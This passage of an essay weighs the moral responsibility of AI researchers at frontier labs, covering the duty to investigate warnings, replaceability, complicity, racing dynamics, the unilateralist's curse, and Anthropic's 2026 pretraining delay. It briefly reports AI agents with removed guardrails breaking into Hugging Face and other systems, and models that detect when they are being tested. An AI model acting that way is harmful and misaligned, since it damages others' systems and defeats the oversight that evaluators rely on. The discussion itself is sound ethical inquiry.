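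Field found two clusters of belief among participants. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw AI as an agent that people might fail to control. Participants who knew the safety concepts were less likely to belong to the first group. For example, 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

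Those least familiar with the research were the least concerned, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing it. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The correlation also does not show which came first, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

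An experiment within the survey could have helped settle this. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news story that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Ignorance may not be the reason sceptics remain unconvinced, or five minutes of reading may be too little to change anyone's mind about such a large subject.

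The sample has other weaknesses. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that Field had attended, and their published average answers fit a group of seven people, so comparisons with the safety researchers mean very little.

Many of the researchers surveyed apparently accept that a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. 77% thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought that people generally overstate them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

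Field took the survey's statements from earlier interviews by Vael Gates, who spoke to about 100 AI experts in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Gates gave them standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. According to Field, Gates noted that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by their peers to more philosophical writing. That preference is understandable, but researchers who dismiss the whole argument because they first met it as a philosopher's thought experiment have not yet examined it.

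### How much inquiry is enough

A duty to investigate needs a limit. Clifford speaks of a universal duty to question all that we believe. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes this as apparently poor advice, and a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" as too vague to be much help.

Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, imagines a walker who strays onto private land. If the walker watched for signs and missed them, he showed the ordinary prudence required of him, and nobody should blame him for not searching the property records at the municipal office. But Rosen adds that an expert entrusted with a high-stakes decision may be at fault for not knowing something extremely difficult to know. An AI researcher at a frontier lab is closer to the expert than to the walker, although most of the people at risk never entrusted the lab with anything.

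Information has value when it might change what we do, and we can use decision theory to calculate that value. Lee-Stronach (2020) argues in *The Problem of Ignorance* that even people who base morality on duties rather than consequences can use this method to decide whether they ought to learn more before acting.

Suppose that a researcher is about to spend a year on a project. If it is safe, it will do an amount of good that we can call 1. If it is dangerous, it will do 30 times as much harm. The researcher thinks there is a 2% chance that it is dangerous, so its expected value is

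0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 30 = 0.38,

and without further information the researcher should go ahead. Now suppose that a careful review would raise an alarm about 80% of dangerous projects and 10% of safe ones. After an alarm, the chance of danger would be 14%, well above the break-even probability of 3.2%, so the researcher should drop the project. If there is no alarm, the researcher goes ahead. The expected value is then

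0.98 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.02 × 0.2 × 30 = 0.76.

The review doubles the project's expected value, even though the researcher was right to think the project was probably safe. The gain of 0.38 is worth about 20 weeks of the researcher's year, so two weeks of inquiry would be well worth doing, but a whole year would be too much.

The review is worth nothing, however, if its result would not change what the researcher does. In this example, someone who puts the chance of danger below about 0.4% before the review should go ahead even after an alarm, and someone who puts it above 13% should stop even after a clean review. Researchers below 0.4% do not need this review, but they do need a good reason for being so confident, since the shipowner would also have put the chance of danger close to zero.

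The size of the possible loss also matters. If the harm were 1,000 times the benefit instead of 30, a researcher who initially put the chance of harm at 2% should drop the project even after a clean review. Only a more thorough review could then justify going ahead.

### Which warnings deserve attention

The most natural objection is that researchers don't have time to investigate every warning. Strangers with theories write to scientists constantly, and a physicist who checked every claim that an experiment would end the world would have no time to run experiments. Clifford considers a busy man who has no time to study a question, and answers, "Then he should have no time to believe." This is a fair reply to a researcher who dismisses the danger without having studied it. But withholding belief doesn't settle whether to continue the work, and continuing is also a choice. Clifford accepts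 that we must often act on probabilities before we have enough evidence to believe.

Researchers have a much stronger duty to investigate a warning if it concerns their own work, just as drivers must look behind their own cars but not every car in the street. The warning should also describe how the harm would happen, in enough detail for evidence to count against it. It deserves more attention if informed people believe it, particularly people who would rather it were false. Higher stakes can justify investigating a less probable claim, but not one that offers no mechanism at all. Otherwise, as in Pascal's mugging, anyone could demand an investigation by alleging a large enough harm.

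Researchers don't have to investigate every warning about their work, even when the claimed stakes are very high. If a stranger tells a researcher that multiplying very large matrices will tear a hole in space, the researcher can delete the message, because there is no mechanism and no physicist believes the claim. The fear that particle colliders would produce strangelets deserved an investigation because it rested on real physics. The warning that training could give AI agents dangerous goals also deserves one, at least from people who train such agents, because it describes a process that researchers can study in the laboratory and many people in the field take it seriously.

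Researchers can also work in stages. An hour is enough to find out whether a claim has a mechanism and any informed support, and most claims will need no more time than that. Checking twenty claims a year this way would take half a working week. The rest might justify a day each, and the few that still look serious might justify the weeks in the example above. Researchers can also share this work. The shipowner didn't have to learn shipbuilding, since he could have hired a surveyor. A researcher can rely on somebody else's assessment if that person is competent, has seen the relevant evidence and does not need a particular answer.

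### What inquiry consists of

Professional codes already include part of the duty to find out. Under the 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading professional society in computing, members should evaluate their systems thoroughly, including possible risks, take extraordinary care with the risks of machine learning, and report signs of danger. If a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, they must be reassessed often as the system evolves in use, or the system should not be deployed. These demands are strict, but the ACM can do little to enforce them, because its main penalty is expulsion and people can work in AI without joining.

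In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) offer a more practical tool, a worksheet of 15 questions about how a paper affects existential risk. They designed it for safety research, and many of the questions are about how the work reduces the danger. Others are about whether it also advances general abilities such as reasoning or planning. The most useful item for a capabilities researcher is a prompt to name one way the work speeds up general capabilities or the arrival of existential risks.

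If a researcher finds a way for AI agents to work for a week without supervision, people might have fewer chances to notice an agent going wrong. The researcher could check whether the agents' records let a person reconstruct what they did, and whether the agents could do the job with fewer permissions. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against looking only for a direct path from a piece of work to a disaster. Accidents in complex systems often have many causes, including pressure to finish quickly and a poor safety culture. The researcher should therefore ask who will use the method and under what pressure, as well as whether the method itself is dangerous.

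However, authors who fill in a worksheet about their own paper may not be impartial. Dent observes that even experienced researchers with the best intentions tend to favour the positive outcomes of their work. It helps to show the answers to someone outside the project and let that person choose some of the tests. At a lab that keeps its methods secret, the reviewer may have to be an employee from another team, who is less independent than an outsider but still better placed than the authors to judge the work.

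### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning, in which people search for reasons to believe what they want to be true, can make an inquiry almost worthless. In the example above, suppose the researcher wants the project to be safe and explains away most of the bad signs, so that the review flags only 20% of dangerous projects instead of 80%. It still flags 10% of safe projects. The expected value of the project with the review falls from 0.76 to 0.40, barely above the 0.38 without it, so the review is now worth about one week of work instead of 20. The researcher will still feel reassured by the result, and if that reassurance leads them to skip a better review, this one could be worse than useless.

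Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, came across the arguments about catastrophic risk long before he acted on them. He had expected human-level AI to be at least decades away, and revised that estimate after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 he wrote that changing his mind had been difficult because it meant questioning his own role and the value of his work, and because most people want to see themselves as contributing something good.

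His account shows that a leading scientist can know an argument for years without properly considering what it implies about his own work. It doesn't show that his new view is correct. He also had new evidence, since ChatGPT was much more capable than he had expected, so his earlier lack of worry may have been partly reasonable. A safety researcher who has built a career on preventing a catastrophe would also find it painful to conclude that there was never much danger.

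Researchers can guard against bias by writing down, before the results arrive, what evidence would change their minds. They can also ask whether they would accept their own reassurances from a rival lab that had built the same system. If not, the reassurances are probably inadequate. People who worry about AI can ask whether they would accept evidence of safety as thin as their evidence of danger.

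Researchers cannot investigate the danger of their work once and consider the matter closed. Clifford writes that if past inquiry cannot answer a doubt, that inquiry was incomplete. A researcher who investigated carefully in 2021 and concluded that no AI system could do serious harm on its own may have been reasonable, but had to investigate again after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

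## Whether one researcher's work makes a difference

A researcher who has investigated the danger and found it serious may still believe that refusing the work would change nothing. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the technology's risks. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

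The excuse depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. A highly replaceable person has a small counterfactual effect, meaning that what happens if they act differs little from what would have happened otherwise. If most AI researchers are highly replaceable, it is hard to defend premise 4, that a person's contribution counts even though others would do the same work.

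### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar excuse in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a young chemist in poor health, has a family to support and cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague dislikes the weapons too, but points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to a rival who would pursue the research much more zealously.

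A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will normally tell George to take the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons would arrive later. Williams objected that consequentialists find this answer obvious. They hold George as responsible for what the rival would do as for what he does himself, so they expect him to set aside his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that useful. Williams thought this demand attacked George's integrity, because his actions would no longer express his own convictions.

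This explains why nobody may simply demand that George take the job. It doesn't explain what is wrong with weapons research, since a rival who sincerely believes in the weapons keeps his integrity by making them. Nor does it give a reason to refuse to an AI researcher who has never worried about catastrophe and has no conviction to betray. Other people's lives can also outweigh integrity. In Williams's companion example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty prisoners by shooting one, and Williams supposed that the consequentialist was right that Jim should shoot.

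Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part with others in causing a harm are accountable for it, even if their own part makes no difference. One of his main examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew noticeably changed the result. On this view, George would share responsibility for whatever the laboratory's weapons did, even though the rival was waiting to take the job.

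Complicity is a reason against taking part, but other reasons can outweigh it. A clerk who joins an occupying army's office to warn people before they are arrested takes part in the occupation, but acts admirably. A charge of complicity also assumes that the joint project is wrong. An AI researcher is complicit in wrongdoing only if the lab imposes a risk it can't justify, so someone who thinks the risk is acceptable won't think the charge applies to them.

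All three views assume the colleague's predictions are right, but someone offered a real job can't be sure what the next candidate would do. A consequentialist should also consider how the job might change George. His managers may notice if he works slowly and hire the rival after all, and after five years of working well enough to stay, he may be as keen as the rival.

### Small shares of a large harm

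Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, imagined 100 hungry bandits who raid a village of 100 people. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. Some later feel guilty, so in the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that causing a hundredth of a harm counts as a hundredth of that harm, even when it is too small to notice.

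That refutes the excuse "my part is tiny", but not "somebody else would have taken my bean". In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered cases closer to the second excuse. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made the difference between life and death, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Similarly, each of several thousand researchers may be replaceable, but if they and all their potential replacements refused, nobody would build the system.

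Parfit also showed that counting shares can lead people to the wrong choice. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own, in which case a fifth person would take your place on the platform. Going elsewhere is better, because the miners will live either way and the ten will die if you join the rescue. Counting shares favors joining, because it credits you with 25 of the hundred miners, even though your joining saves no additional miners.

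The fact that someone else would do a job can be an excellent reason to do something else, as in the miners example, but it is not always an excuse for doing the job, as the gunmen example shows. The rescuer relies on the fifth person so that he can save more lives elsewhere, while each gunman uses the other's shot to excuse a killing that helps nobody. A researcher who takes a dangerous job to make it less dangerous has a reason like the rescuer's, but one who takes it for the salary and says that someone else would have taken it sounds more like a gunman.

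### The calculation for one researcher

Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and 10,000 researchers share the responsibility equally. The expected toll is 400 million deaths, or 40,000 for each researcher. If others would make 95% of a researcher's contribution anyway, the remaining 5% comes to 2,000 expected deaths.

This assumes that the replacement would be exactly as careful. Let r be the fraction of the work that the replacement would do and k the danger of each unit of that work compared with the original researcher's. By taking the job, the researcher adds

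40,000 × (1 − rk)

expected deaths. A negative result means that taking the job saves lives.

| Share replaced | Replacement 20% safer | Equally safe | 10% more dangerous | 50% more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24,000 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 10,000 |
| 75% | 16,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | −5,000 |
| 95% | 9,600 | 2,000 | −1,800 | −17,000 |

If a researcher is 95% replaceable, taking the job reduces expected harm as soon as the replacement would be about 5% more dangerous, a difference that no researcher could measure. At 50%, the replacement would have to be twice as dangerous. People who are almost completely replaceable therefore have little idea whether taking the job would cause deaths or prevent them. People who are hard to replace need much better evidence that the next candidate would be reckless before they can conclude that taking the job would save lives.

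The 95% figure is only an illustration and is probably too high for many researchers. When one person leaves a labour market, pay rises slightly, which attracts some new people and leads employers to fill fewer posts. In the standard model of supply and demand, the fraction of a job that disappears is d/(d + s), where d and s measure how strongly employers and workers respond to a change in pay. If they respond equally, half the job disappears. For 95% replacement, workers would have to respond 19 times as strongly as employers. That may be realistic for a junior post with hundreds of qualified applicants, but not for a specialist whom several labs are trying to hire. A lab that pays someone millions of dollars a year evidently doesn't expect the next applicant to do the job nearly as well.

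Replaceability also reduces the good a researcher does. If others would have caused 95% of the harm anyway, they would presumably have found 95% of the cures too. The ratio of benefit to loss and the break-even probability therefore stay the same. A researcher who takes credit for a full share of the cures but accepts only a twentieth of the risk is applying the discount only to the harm.

The project's expected toll is 400 million deaths, so the average share for each of its 10,000 researchers is 40,000. Each researcher's marginal share is only 2,000, which is how much the expected toll would fall if that person left and everyone else reacted. Marginal shares don't have to add up to the total. Here they add up to only 20 million, but in other cases they can add up to more than the total. If a project needs five specialists and none has a substitute, each of them could stop it alone, so each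 has a marginal share equal to the whole.

Someone deciding whether to accept a job should start with the marginal share, while a government deciding whether to stop the entire project should use the 400 million. People make a mistake when they apply the marginal figure to the project and conclude that little is at stake because nobody makes much difference.

A replaceable researcher can still change when a discovery is made. If Hinton had become a carpenter, somebody else would probably have made his discoveries, but perhaps years later. Suppose that a discovery brings superintelligence forward by one day, and that a full year of safety research lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Losing a day of that research then means about 220,000 more expected deaths. By Barnett's count, the earlier arrival could save up to 170,000 people who would have died that day, so the discovery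 does more harm than good. If a year of safety research lowered the risk by only half a point, the discovery would do more good than harm. In both cases the researcher's work makes a difference, even if somebody else would have made the discovery soon afterwards.

### Careful people at the frontier

One argument for joining the race is that a replacement might be more dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls wondering, before Anthropic existed, whether to work in AI at all. He decided that the danger depended on how people built the technology. He thought a company that built it carefully could publish safety methods for others to adopt, attract talented people who cared about responsible practices, and better inform the public about the risks. Anthropic could therefore make the overall risk lower than if it did not exist.

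Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) adds that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Only his own account supports the story about recruits, and a rival can copy a practice without becoming much safer. But CA23's critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy.

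A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops AI quickly and only a 60% chance when anyone else does, stopping on its own would be a bad bet for Anthropic.

The comparison leaves out how Anthropic's participation affects everyone's chances. Suppose the careful lab has a one-in-three chance of reaching superintelligence first. If it stays, the chance of a good outcome is ⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 60%, or about 67%, compared with 60% if it stops. But if its presence makes all the labs hurry, lowering the chance of a good outcome by seven percentage points whichever lab wins, the advantage disappears. Amodei concedes a real tension here, because his strategy works better for a company in the lead, and leading also accelerates the field.

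Researchers can also easily misjudge the 80% and the 60% in their own favour. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what would happen if Google controlled the technology. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to put more emphasis on safety. Both groups may have been right about their rivals, but each added another developer competing at the frontier.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) discusses whether a good person would join an organisation like this. It quotes an exchange in which Scott Alexander argues that someone who hates war need not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and that a country should not give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace prefers a comparison in which some Mexican drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government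 first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

Alexander's comparison with the Ukrainian army works only if being ahead lets the careful lab do something protective. The army stops invaders by fighting them, but a lab does not stop its rivals' systems from escaping control by building a similar system. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes Alexander's plan as having the good companies build the most dangerous AI with as long a lead as possible, spend that lead making it safer, and release it just before the reckless companies catch up. (SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the policy that Alexander opposes.) Buterin thinks Alexander's plan amounts to the same as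 the openly nationalist plan of racing because "we are the good guys".

That goes a little too far, since Alexander's companies would stop to work on safety and the nationalists might not. Until the companies stop, however, the two plans require the same research at the same speed, and much depends on how long the careful lab could then wait before its rivals caught up. CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Bostrom expected good safety progress to continue for much longer than that, so a short lead would help but would end while there was still useful safety work to do.

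So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, does not claim to know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology more safely than the competition. But So8res argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances. This is a good test of whether a lab sincerely regrets being in a race, because a lab that does should be putting serious effort into ending it, even if that somewhat weakens its position.

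The argument for having a careful lab doesn't automatically justify each careful person's decision to work there. Anthropic attracts many applicants who worry about safety, so someone who turns down a job there may simply make room for another person with the same worries. At a reckless lab, the next applicant would probably be less careful, but a careful newcomer would also have less influence. The argument that someone worse would take the job is therefore strongest where a careful person can achieve least. If every careful employee left a lab at once, its culture could change completely, but one departure among thousands would hardly affect it. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point against Alexander in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, arguing that an extreme campaign for unilateral stopping could damage the careful labs' plan, but that a few more people stopping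 might even help it.

### When safety work adds to the danger

Many careful people at frontier labs do safety research, but even this work can speed up capabilities. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI follow human wishes. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. OpenAI also used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money into the AI race.

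Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that safety measures can be dangerous even if they work. Imagine watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. You should not give it to her. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

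1. A safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures make us expect the first failure to come when AI is more powerful.
4. If we expect an act to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

The argument does not count against sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't grow more dangerous over time. It would fail for AI only if safety improved faster than the danger grew. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this is possible, since fallible people have to write the rules and operate the shutdown switches. Safety also needs precision, whereas a powerful system could do enormous damage almost at random. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye at all.

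They count the deaths of 10,000 people as a failure, and we can use this number to see how demanding the argument is. Suppose that without safety work, a weak system will kill 10,000 people and the world will then give up on powerful AI. Safety work prevents that disaster, but a later system then has some chance of killing all 8 billion people. If that chance is above one in 800,000, the safety work causes more deaths in expectation than it prevents, and no lab could show that the risk from its systems is below that level.

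This example depends on the phrase "after which the world gives up". If developers would carry on regardless, the early disaster would add 10,000 deaths without reducing the later danger. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar problem. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it means the first successful attack will be bigger, but you should obviously do it. They answer that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. So their argument holds only if early failures stop or slow the development of stronger systems, either because they frighten people or because nobody wants to use systems that keep failing.

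Early failures do seem to have some effect of this kind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the break-in at Hugging Face led the company to pause its model training. Amodei cites the same incident as one of two reasons he became convinced that AI companies must slow down. If safety work had only delayed the break-in until the agents were stronger, it might have been worse than no safety work at all.

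But the break-in killed nobody, so the world can apparently learn something without a disaster as large as Cappelen and colleagues have in mind. Safety research can even produce warnings, by making agents' mistakes easier to see or by provoking mistakes under controlled conditions. The argument is a much more serious objection to methods that remove the visible signs of a problem without fixing its cause. A safety researcher worried about this argument should therefore ask whether a new method would let people notice a failure sooner, and whether the lab would use the improvement as a reason to build a more powerful system.

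### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement among careful people can itself create danger, because when any member of a group can take a step alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

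Suppose that a step in AI development is in fact harmful, and that each of five labs has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one lab takes it is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

If ten labs judge independently and each is right four times out of five, there is an 89% chance that at least one will do the harmful thing. This can happen even if no lab is greedy or careless.

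If the labs all relied on the same tests, they would tend to make the same mistakes. The chance that at least one would wrongly go ahead would then be closer to 20%, so 67% is too high for labs that copy one another's methods. A better remedy is to make the decision depend on the group. If a lab took the step only when at least three of the five independently judged it safe, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 6%. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that, when people can't set up such a vote, each should give weight to the fact that others could have acted and chose not to.

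The same arithmetic is a reason not to let any single lab veto a step. If a step is beneficial and each of five labs independently has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, requiring unanimous consent would block it 67% of the time. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to pool judgements, and to be more cautious when a mistaken step could be irreversible but a mistaken delay could be reversed.

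The curse also helps to explain why George's rival is keener than George. People who think a job is too dangerous turn it down, so it tends to go to someone who thinks it is safe. If the pessimists are right, the work is left to the people who are most wrong about it. This supports the consequentialist's advice to George, but following that advice can make matters worse. In the example, a lab that correctly sees the harm knows there is a 59% chance that at least one of its four rivals will take the step anyway. It may conclude that it should take the step first and more carefully. If every lab reasons this way, the chance that the step is taken rises from 67% to 100%, because labs that see the harm now take a step they would not have taken alone.

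### What one lab's delay achieves

In November 2026, Anthropic tested what a single lab can do by delaying its next model. Amodei announced that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that more than 100 technical employees were moving from capabilities teams to projects such as alignment.

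The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later as a result, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic did not stop its other research and development, so it could keep improving its methods while the pretraining waited. The estimated delay in dangerous capabilities is about 6% of the six weeks, similar to the 5% that remained of the replaceable researcher's contribution.

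Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that such a wait, if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is larger than that of the pretraining delay because the wait applies again with every new model. It is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide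 that much time.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks the 14 days are absurdly inadequate. He calculates that even if it took six more generations of models to reach the point of no return, the waits would total only 84 days. He believes that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever their rivals do. This argument is persuasive if the lab's restraint does delay the outcome. Amodei would answer that a complete stop might hasten it by leaving the frontier to less careful companies. That answer is a much weaker objection to a somewhat longer wait, because Anthropic would still be in the race.

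A delay of two or three days may still be worthwhile. By Barnett's count, a delay of two and a half days could cause at most about 425,000 deaths, so it is justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in 19,000. Six weeks of work on alignment and security could plausibly do that. Reassigning 100 researchers may matter more than the delay. A lab can replace an engineer who leaves a capabilities team, but if the lab itself moves 100 engineers to safety work, their old positions stay empty unless it chooses to fill them.

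Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic would not have delayed its work at all, though a different commenter thought an employee would expose such a pretence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that all frontier developers needed to slow down predictably and in a way others could verify.

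The estimate of two to three days also leaves out any effect on other companies. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a conditional pause, in which one lab stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. Such a lab risks falling somewhat behind, but it could still compete. If Anthropic's delay raised the chance of a year-long slowdown across the industry by one percentage point, it would add more than three and a half days of expected delay, which is more than its estimated direct effect. Nobody has measured that chance, but 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that describes the intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

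## Staying, speaking out, leaving or stopping together

A researcher who takes the danger seriously can carry on as before or resign, but can also stay and try to make the work safer, refuse parts of it, warn the public, or persuade others to stop at the same time. In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers who agreed about the danger made opposite choices.

### Coxon and Hubinger

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they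 were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that it would, because a lab under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also worried that models now regularly detect when people are testing them. The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) quotes another objection from Coxon's posts, that the last stage of the race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

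Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He said little about why he was staying, only that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". He added that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, notes that Hubinger considered the current risk low. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains his choice by arguing that any lab that stops leaves the lead to whoever worries least, which may well be his view, though his post does not say so.

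Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. The public therefore has good reason to treat the number carefully. The objection matters less for judging Hubinger, because what he ought to do depends partly on what he believes.

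### Newport's reply

The computer scientist Cal Newport replied the next day in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He accused Anthropic's staff of announcing that they were building a weapon of mass destruction, that they probably could not keep it from going off, and that they had no interest in stopping. That overstates what they wrote. Hubinger did not say that extinction was likely, and neither he nor his colleague Samuel Marks, who also supported Coxon, said they had no interest in stopping.

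More usefully, Newport asked exactly what the labs should stop. An AI agent is an ordinary program that sends a language model a description of its goal and situation, carries out whatever actions the model returns, and repeats the process. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. Newport thinks the ones that broke into other companies' systems that summer were unusual because they had hacking tools, a model with its guardrails removed and few limits on what they could execute, and because they ran unsupervised for long periods. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing this narrow kind of agent with almost no loss of revenue. He doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent, but thinks they can still do great harm.

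If Newport is right that little would be lost without such work, its benefit would be close to zero, and a researcher who gives catastrophe even a very small probability has enough reason to refuse it. But the break-ins happened during tests of what the models could do, and a lab that never ran such tests would know less about the danger. The dangerous agents also differ from ordinary ones mainly in their tools and permissions. A pretraining researcher like Coxon improves the model that both kinds run on, so he could not have kept his job and given up only the dangerous part.

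### Is it insincere or wrong to stay?

Newport was angry that people could say their industry had a 10% chance of killing everyone and still work in it. The apparent contradiction is that anyone who really believed this would surely quit, so those who stay must be either insincere or acting wrongly.

Critics have a weak case that the labs exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations or to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its head of alignment science said that it had no plan for its central problem. The number was also ordinary for the field, since the median AI researcher in the surveys gave 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

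Whether Hubinger is acting wrongly depends on whether his own work makes it more or less likely that AI will kill everyone. His 10% credence doesn't measure that, because it is his estimate of the risk given what all the labs are doing. Lowering a 10% risk by one part in 100,000 would save 8,000 lives in expectation, and raising it by the same proportion would lose as many. A higher credence would make it more important for him to know which he is doing, but he couldn't learn the answer from it.

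The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends this position in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), where he explains why he left a large charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He believes that nobody has an adequate plan for superintelligence and that its medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk. He writes that in a wiser world no company, including Anthropic, would be allowed to build it. The only justification he finds viable is that somebody else may build it anyway.

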